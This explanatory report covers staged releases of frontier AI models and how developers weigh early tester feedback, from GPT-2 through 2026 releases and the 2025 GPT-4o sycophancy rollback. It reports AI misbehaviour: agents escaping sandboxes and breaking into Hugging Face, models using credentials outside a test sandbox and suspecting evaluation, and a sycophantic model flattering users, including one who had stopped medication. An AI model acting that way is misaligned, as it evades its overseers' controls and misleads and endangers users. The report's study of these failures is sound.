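# Staged release of frontier AI systems and the weight given to early tester feedback

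## What is a staged release, and who tests an AI system early?

When a company finishes training a new AI model, a small number of people use it before the public does. Staff try it on their own work, a few outside specialists probe it, and some customers may run it on a task they care about. The company then decides whether to widen access, keep it as it is, narrow it, or cancel the release. It has far less evidence than a month of public use would provide, because it is still deciding whether to allow that use.

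In a staged release, a developer gives access to a new AI system in steps, each to more people or with fewer restrictions than the last, and decides after each step whether to continue. This makes each decision less drastic than a single decision to release the whole system. The last step is general availability, when any customer can use the model under the normal terms. A developer can offer a chat window first and only later let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or connect it to tools that act on a computer. It can also release a weaker version of the model before the full one, which is what OpenAI meant by "staged release" in 2019.

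Each step of a staged release produces evidence while the possible damage is still small. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, advises developers to consider ways of deploying a model that yield real-world evidence about its risks without creating serious misuse risks. A developer with excellent tests before launch and excellent monitoring afterwards would learn little from going slowly, particularly if the new model is only slightly better than models already on sale. The case for staging is therefore strongest when those other checks are weak.

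### GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained to write by predicting the next word across 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a model's weights and a large enough computer can run it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model's weights out of concern that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The company instead published a version with 124 million parameters (its early posts give slightly lower counts for the smaller versions). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

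People immediately disagreed about whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai website the next day, set out a case for publishing it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that researchers have to consider how others will misuse what they release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. It never claimed that it could keep such a model from the public permanently, since other researchers had the skill to reproduce it.

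In May 2019 OpenAI named the plan "staged release" and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with a pause after each one to assess its effects. It published a 355-million-parameter version that month, a 774-million one in August, and the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). The first and last releases were about nine months apart. During the pauses OpenAI shared the larger, unpublished versions with outside partners, so the full GPT-2 already had testers when the public had only a model a quarter of its size.

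The partners' findings were mixed. In August OpenAI reported that two Cornell University researchers had shown readers news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post. It added that a partner's finding, or malicious use of that version, could still change its plan for the full model.

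By November, Cornell researchers had scored the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. Comparing the full model with the 774-million version was sensible for that decision, because people already had the smaller version on their computers. But it is risky for a developer to compare each model only with the previous release, because small increases can add up to a large one. The full model scored only 0.19 higher than the 774-million version, but 0.84 higher than the 355-million version.

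Other evidence was more worrying. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. However, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It had also spoken with more than five groups who had already replicated GPT-2, so further delay would achieve less.

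OpenAI had said in advance that a stage could end in a decision not to proceed, but none did. It never said how bad a finding would have to be to prompt that decision, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence influenced the release.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of GPT-2's release, because once people have downloaded a model's weights they can copy, alter and share them, and the developer cannot disable those copies. NIST warns that after wide publication the options for rolling a model back are "severely limited". In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), written for two models with published weights, OpenAI says that determined attackers could train away the model's refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access. A developer who finds a fault partway through this kind of release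 can withhold the next version but cannot withdraw the one already published.

When people use a model through an app or an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Because the developer hosts the model, it can limit the number of requests, add a filter, cut off one customer, or restore the old model for everyone. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranged the release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and the tradeoff it described still holds. Hosting a model lets its owner track use and revoke access, but it limits what outside researchers can study and leaves power with a few large companies.

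Hosting also protects a staged plan only while the weights remain private. In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. Even without a leak, users can share passwords or screens.

European policy now recognises staged release as a safety measure. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary text that developers can sign to show that they meet their legal duties. Its safety part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives examples of safety measures, including limiting API access to vetted users, widening access on the basis of monitoring, and keeping the weights private at first. Signatories also promise to proceed only if they judge the model's most serious, large-scale risks acceptable,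 and otherwise to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. A recall would do little about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### The people who meet a model first

An early tester is anyone outside the training team who uses or examines a model before general release. Companies use different stages, and some skip a group of testers or run two groups at once, but testers usually get access to a model in roughly the following order.

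The developer's own staff test a new model first. They can watch it change from week to week, sometimes before all its safeguards have been added, and they use it for work whose results they can check. However, they cannot see how it will respond to people unlike themselves, and they are unusually skilled at getting good answers from an AI system. Their evidence includes bug reports, remarks to colleagues, and whether they keep choosing the new model while the old one is still available.

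Some employees test the model as a separate task. In an expert spot check, experienced staff use the model by hand and report a judgement without a score. They can notice problems that no existing test measures, such as an odd tone or an answer that is correct but useless. They cannot establish how often these problems occur, because one person can get through only so many conversations. "Something feels off" is a real observation when it comes from someone who has used many models, but it is very hard to compare with a numerical result.

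Outside evaluators include research groups, government institutes and specialists in fields such as biology or computer security. Many of them do red-teaming, a structured search for flaws in which testers act as attackers would. They usually reach the model through an API, with limited time and without the training data or the developer's internal results, and they deliver a written report, often with scores. The developer also decides whether to invite them again. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises the concern that auditors may expect to lose early access if they share unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets it. Such a board would also bring in testers the developer would not have thought of.

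Partner customers are companies that try the model inside their own products. They often run it on real work alongside the model they already pay for, which gives them a better comparison than most testers have. But a law firm, for example, learns how the model handles contracts and nothing about how it talks to a lonely teenager. Partners send back figures from their private tests and lists of failures. Some also supply a positive quotation for launch day, which is weaker evidence.

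Opt-in users are members of the public who choose to try a preview. They make a wider variety of requests than a company could invent. But because they volunteered, they tend to be keener and more forgiving of flaws than the average customer, and they know they are using something new. They complain freely, and the developer also gets their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and social media posts.

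The last group is a random share of ordinary users, who do not volunteer. The developer switches them to the new model, often without telling them, and compares them with everyone else. Each person sees only their own conversations and may not notice any change. The evidence is a usage figure, such as how many people came back the next day. It is the only evidence on this list that comes from a fair sample of the people who will use the model, but it also explains the least. If the number of people coming back rises by one per cent, the developer cannot tell from that figure whether the model became more helpful or just more pleasant.

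### The basic terms of testing

Most of the numbers in a release decision come from offline evaluations and A/B tests. An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users. Every model gets the same prompts and the results are easy to score, but a good score is weak evidence of how the model will perform in difficult real-world conditions. An A/B test gives the new model to a random share of users and compares their behavior with that of users who still have the old one. Random assignment matters because people who ask to try a new model tend to be people who like new things, which would skew the comparison. An A/B test that counts only how many users return will not show whether the new model is bad for them.

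A test result applies only to the exact version tested. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and the released version may differ from it. NIST suggests giving experts intermediate checkpoints for open-ended experiments. This allows more time for testing, but the results may not hold for the released version.

Developers publish the results in a system card, their own report on a model's capabilities, the tests it went through and the risks known at publication. OpenAI called its 2025 document for models with published weights a model card instead, because other people would build the systems around those models.

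If a fault appears after release, the developer can withdraw the new version and restore the previous one, which is called a rollback. A rollback does not remove the emails and computer code that the faulty version has already written.

A release test can raise a false alarm, which stops a sound model, or miss a fault, which lets a flawed model through. Making the test more sensitive reduces missed faults but causes more false alarms, just as a more sensitive smoke alarm detects more fires but also goes off more often for burnt toast. Reducing both errors takes more or better evidence. The right balance depends partly on whether the developer can roll the model back. A missed fault in a hosted model may cause some days of harm, while the same fault in published weights is permanent, so a developer about to publish weights has good reason to accept more false alarms.

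At the end of an early stage, a developer therefore has to weigh an expert's unease, an evaluator's report, some complaints and a usage figure, gathered from different people and perhaps from different checkpoints. Statistical tools such as likelihood ratios and sequential tests help with part of this, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each item. Do developers give early signals too much weight, and how much should they give them?

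## How does a frontier model move from internal use to general release?

A developer decides several times whether to let more people use a new model, and early testers supply only part of the evidence for each decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026 divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

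### OpenAI's three stages

During research the model is still in training and few people use it. The main danger is that it takes actions on a computer that nobody asked for, so OpenAI keeps it in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with limited permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes alone. It rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models train without a live internet connection, and added a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

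Training also produces the earliest evidence about how a model behaves. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that it tracks signs of misbehaviour at successive steps of a training run and uses them to help decide whether to continue or change the run. It has this evidence before any tester has talked to the model.

During internal deployment, employees start using the model for their work. They can connect it to the wider internet and the company's code, internal infrastructure and Slack messages, so a mistake can now do serious damage. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on real-time monitoring for attempts to bypass security limits or send data where it should not go.

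OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Employees encountered new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

External deployment exposes a model to many more users, including people who want to misuse it. Employees don't represent the public well in either respect, because they have little reason to attempt a cyberattack with their employer's model and are too few to run into a rare fault.

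OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. It can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and, under the *Preparedness Framework*, may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

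How early safeguards must be ready depends on the model's capability level. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model is rated "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, because such a model could do harm long before a launch review.

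These rules leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient. It says the conclusions of a stage review "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the group sees.

In August 2026 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated back to 2023. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already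 use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make rigorous for AI, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

A safety case requires the developer to show that a model is safe, so a lack of fault reports from early testers would count in the model's favor only if the testers were in a position to notice faults. In a review that only checks whether anyone has found a fault, a lack of reports counts in the model's favor even if they were not.

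OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company may reassess a model's risks after deployment, using monitoring, investigations of serious incidents and lessons from its other released models.

### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic describes who can use each of its models more clearly than how a model moves from one group of users to the next. Its most capable model line comes in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains how security teams and life scientists can apply for access. Anthropic said it hoped to open an earlier version, Mythos 5, "more broadly in the future", but it gave no date and no test that the model would have to pass first.

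Google publishes a rule for the last step. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of Google's danger thresholds can go on general release only after a governance body inside the company accepts the safety case for it. Google still makes the judgement, but the rule specifies the kind of evidence required at this stage.

Rules about when to stop are more common than rules about when to widen access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, lists shared commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, to set timetables for evaluation, and to have internal and external oversight. A halting rule doesn't specify how much favourable evidence is enough to admit more customers. Most releases fall between the point where a developer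 must stop and the point where it has enough evidence to expand.

### How customers tested Claude Opus 4.6

Partner customers usually get access to a model shortly before launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four of them tested Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers, Shopify provides software for online shops, and bolt.new and Lovable let people build apps by describing what they want. The four companies had a pre-production version for only days and used it on their own work.

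Each company combined scores with hands-on impressions. Harvey ran the model through its own benchmark of legal work, where it scored 90.2%, and also asked experienced lawyers to try it. Lovable ran benchmarks while its engineers built apps in expert spot checks they called "vibe checks". Testers at bolt.new kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another. This is a sensible precaution, because when one engineer reports that a model mishandles databases, matching reports from colleagues who have read the first may add little evidence.

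The choice of tasks favored the new model. One bolt.new developer gave Opus 4.6 a bug that the previous model had failed to fix more than five times, and it found the cause on its first attempt. Lovable's engineering lead used a subway-mapping project on which earlier models had got stuck. These improvements are real, and customers have good reason to try their hardest problems first, but a test made up of the old model's failures can only show gains. To find out whether the new model is worse at anything, testers also need to give it tasks that the old model did well. A fixed benchmark such as Harvey's can reveal declines if someone compares the results task by task.

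Anthropic says that early testers "directly inform" which version of the model it ships, but it does not describe any change that a tester caused or explain what it does when testers disagree. A few days is too short to train a new model from scratch, so the feedback probably affects smaller choices, such as which of several candidate versions to launch or which known faults to fix first. The customers who tested the model were also preparing to offer it to their own users on launch day, so they had little reason to argue for a long delay.

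Anthropic chose which quotations to publish. It admitted that some of the feedback was less than glowing, yet the article contains no specific complaint about the model, and one Shopify engineer said he had no substantial feedback. Readers can learn from the article how customers test a model, but not how many testers were disappointed or why.

### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and decided not to make it generally available. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the decision unusual. The model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had published a 244-page report on the model, its first such report for a model it did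 not offer for sale.

Anthropic instead gave access to a group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing, to give the defenders of critical software a "head start". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This reason for choosing them does not depend on whether the first partners had found anything wrong with the model.

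Anthropic next widened access on 9 June, relying on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was releasing Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with protections to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. On the same day, in collaboration with the US government, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Export controls then made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. Anthropic apologised to its customers and later restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. Neither the loss of access nor its return had much to do with testers' experience of the model.

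Anthropic could offer much more evidence when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The two share one underlying model, and Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable can go to all users because of its safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that three outside organisations had tested the model before release. Anthropic had also run it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

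The improvement from 21% to 3.1% is large, but some of it could come from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 recognising that they were being tested. Both said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. The drop in blocks doesn't show whether this is true, because it could mean that the filter raises fewer false alarms or that it misses more dangerous requests. Testing the claim requires sending the filter requests it should block and counting how many get through.

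OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June 2026, at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited access to it at first.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security research, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable weaknesses while staying within the limits a researcher sets. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capabilities "Critical" and offered it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the less restricted tier of its programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI said it would widen access over time.

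Much of the evidence OpenAI published for GPT-6 Cyber concerned whether the model would stay within its permitted scope. In tests, it refrained from attacking services outside that scope 99.93% of the time, and 100% of the time with the instructions OpenAI uses in deployment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, refrained 94.49% of the time without those instructions. But OpenAI ran the tests itself. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, so it may have been better prepared for this kind of test than for an unfamiliar situation.

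Testing also changed the release of GPT-6 Cyber. Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, tried the model in a mock power plant. The model found two previously unknown weaknesses in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI refined the model's safeguards after this testing.

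### Four reasons to restrict a release

Each of these releases began with a small group of users, but the developers restricted them for different reasons. Those reasons determine how much the testers' opinions matter. It helps to ask what would end the restriction.

A developer may limit access to a model at first to learn about its faults. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 to four customers for this purpose, and OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model also served it. The stage ends when testers stop finding serious problems or the developer has fixed them. The testers' reports are decisive at this stage because the developer set it up to get them.

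A developer may restrict access to a model to limit harm, which is why Anthropic separates Fable from Mythos. The restriction can end when the safeguards are strong enough to stop people who are trying to get past them, and praise from customers is not evidence of that. Complaints are skewed evidence too, because a biologist whose harmless question Fable blocks will probably say so, while a criminal who gets an answer will keep quiet. Feedback from ordinary users therefore pushes a developer towards weaker safeguards, and the developer needs to balance it by hiring testers to attack them.

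Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. A restriction of this kind should end when defenders have fixed the most important software, or when attackers have an equally good tool and the delay no longer helps. The best partners for this purpose are those with the most to protect, but they may not be good at reporting faults.

It is also hard to say when defenders have had enough time. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Anthropic that each round of work with a new Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, but that Mythos 5.2 had still roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Each stronger model can find weaknesses that the previous one missed, so defenders need another head start.

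A developer may also restrict a model to satisfy a government. The GPT-5.6 preview began with a government request, and Mythos 5 became available again after a government approval. Such a restriction ends when officials agree that it should. They may look at test results, but a developer cannot end the restriction by collecting better reviews. The thirteen days between the GPT-5.6 preview and its public release do not measure how many faults the preview users found.

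One release can serve several of these purposes. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Cyber to a small group to limit harm and help defenders, and it also learned something from Dragos. Developers go wrong when they treat success at one purpose as success at another. Suppose a company gives a model to fifty vetted security firms for three months and sees no misuse. Because the company chose firms it trusted, the trial is weak evidence about what will happen when anyone can sign up. The trial would be better evidence about ordinary faults, such as a tendency to delete files, since trustworthy people run into those as well.

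### Objections to staging

A sceptic would say that most new models are only slightly better than the last one, which is already in public use. Millions of people using the old model have revealed more about its behaviour than fifty testers could in a month. A delay keeps useful improvements from customers, and it may achieve nothing if a competitor releases a similar model the following week. On this view, a developer should reserve staged release for large jumps in capability and send every other model straight to general release, because it can still roll back a bad update.

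This is a good argument for routine updates to a hosted model, but it requires the developer to know beforehand that a step is small, and version numbers are a poor guide. On FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. Behaviour can also change without much change in ability. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised version of its general model GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to refuse fewer security requests. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) reports that the specialised version completed 95% of advanced requests, such as combining several weaknesses into one attack, while the standard version completed 1.5%. OpenAI placed both models at the same capability level, "High", so a sceptic who looked only at that rating would have called this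 a small step.

The argument also fails if a model's safety depends mostly on its safeguards. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3% of them, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted-access model, found 78.3%. Opus 5.5 was more widely available, so it relied on its safeguards to keep that ability from ordinary users. A small change to such safeguards could matter more than a large gain in intelligence, so a developer should test them again even when the model has hardly changed.

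Another complaint is that staging lets companies and governments choose who benefits. Project Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and they could fix their software months before a small security firm had access to a comparable tool. US export controls can also cut off a hospital in another country, however carefully it would use the model.

Anthropic's best defence of limiting early access is that it chose partners by how many other people depend on them. When the Linux Foundation's developers or Apple's engineers fix a weakness, the fix also protects people who have never heard of the programme. OpenAI similarly uses its own computing power to find and repair flaws in open-source software for free. Both approaches work well for widely shared software, but they do less for a small company whose custom software nobody else will check. That company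 has to apply for access and wait.

Even researchers who are accepted may not get enough access. The Vanguard USA relayed a complaint from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the more restricted tier of OpenAI's programme, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the protections from models with published weights. Figures from August partly support them. With Daybreak Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of the advanced requests, barely more than the 1.5% for the general public. The low score on attack techniques was partly by design, because OpenAI intended the tier for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. But defenders sometimes have to carry out an attack to prove that a weakness is real.

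The value of restricting access to a model depends mainly on how far it is ahead of freely available models. A large lead lets defenders with access fix weaknesses that nobody else can find yet. If attackers can already download something nearly as good, the restriction slows down honest researchers and does little to hinder criminals. The gap can change within months, so a developer that restricts a model to give defenders a head start should measure the gap regularly and publish the results.

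## Why did good user metrics outweigh testers' doubts in the GPT-4o update?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it had reached everyone. OpenAI had first tried it on a small share of users, although a sceptic of staging would send a routine update to a hosted model straight to the public. Those users liked it, but some of the company's expert testers had doubts. OpenAI sided with the users, and a week later it published a detailed account of why that was a mistake.

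The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Some replies were merely silly, as when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes a report from a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

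### How OpenAI reviewed an update in 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each combining many small changes that engineers had tested separately. To build a candidate update, OpenAI trained the model on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each response. The signals measured whether the answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it fitted the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it. If user approval has enough weight, a model can earn more reward by being agreeable than by being right.

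OpenAI then reviewed each candidate in several ways. Offline evaluations measured maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Staff also ran expert spot checks, called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations tested whether the model would help people do harm, and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. If a model might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and ran red-teaming. Finally, OpenAI gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test.

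OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch, and those mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. OpenAI later admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was less robust and less formal. A user who wants encouragement for a bad decision is not malicious, so a sycophantic model could do harm without failing the tests that could block its launch.

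### What changed in training

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing changes one at a time can miss this problem, because several changes can each make a model slightly more agreeable without anyone objecting, yet have an obvious effect together.

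Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

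*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account of the rollback, describes learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of shaping a model. The April update may therefore have changed how much the ratings counted. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison instead got the impression that OpenAI was training on them for the first time, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years.

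### The decision to launch

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller history of the decision, based on interviews The New York Times held with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off.

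OpenAI decided to launch the GPT-4o update because of positive signals from users, despite its team's unease. The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. No test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, taking the update from a small test group to the public on ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

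### Why the A/B test was weak evidence

OpenAI's A/B test recorded ratings, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. People tend to rate an answer highly when it is useful, but also when it praises them. A better model and a more flattering model would both have produced good results, so OpenAI could not tell from the results which one it had. These measurements work for most faults. If the update had ruined ChatGPT's ability to write code, for example, programmers would have clicked thumbs-down. Sycophancy is harder to detect this way because it raises the ratings.

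A 2023 Anthropic study, cited by Georgetown Law, had already found that preference models (programs that predict which answers people will prefer) often favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one that contradicted the user.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings in training, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of rating. The A/B users brought new conversations, but the new reward was meant to produce higher ratings, which could rise without the model becoming more useful. The higher ratings were therefore weak evidence that the model had improved.

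Return visits look like a more independent measure, since OpenAI did not mention training on them. However, the Model Behavior team had complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, which could also raise return visits. OpenAI also had reason to doubt that heavy use meant success. The previous autumn, it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although heavy use may not have caused them, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

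The harm from sycophancy can also take longer to appear than a good rating does. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery that pleases a user on the first day may do real damage after a month of encouraging a delusion, and that user may well keep clicking thumbs-up. In any case, people in crisis make up a small part of a small sample, so their experience would hardly change an average.

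The comparison had another flaw, which became clear only after the rollback. OpenAI restored a late-March version, known internally as GG, which was presumably also the old version in the A/B test, and GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and in March he had started receiving puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. So even an A/B test that measured sycophancy would have shown only how much worse HH was than an already sycophantic model.

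### Why the testers' warning was hard to use

The experts were well placed to notice the sycophancy. They knew the Model Spec, which tells models to avoid it, and the Model Behavior team had worked on ChatGPT's voice for years. They were judging whether the model behaved well, not whether they enjoyed its praise. Training had rewarded users' clicks, but nothing suggests that it had rewarded these experts' approval. Their unease was therefore the only evidence in the review that bore on sycophancy and did not depend on users' approval.

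But "slightly off" does not identify a specific fault or a way to fix it. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A manager could reasonably have taken this as a matter of taste, because people who are used to one model's tone often dislike the next one's. How much weight such a remark deserves depends partly on how often testers' objections to earlier updates had turned out to be right, which OpenAI did not publish.

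The testers' warning also came late, after engineers had combined the changes and HH had performed best in the A/B test. Holding HH back would have delayed its improvements too, and a tester who disliked its manner could not tell which change to remove.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries make the warning sound clearer than OpenAI did. Three employees told them that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The team complained that HH validated users with over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the testers used the word "sycophancy" among themselves but it never reached the formal review. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and the reporters relied partly on anonymous staff, so neither account is conclusive. If the employees are right, the main problem was that nobody had to answer the team's objection before the launch.

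In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He is right about the outcome, but a rule that let any uneasy expert stop an update would probably stop many good ones. OpenAI said it had to choose between launching the update and withholding it on subjective grounds alone, but it could also have taken a few days to develop a way to measure the problem testers had raised.

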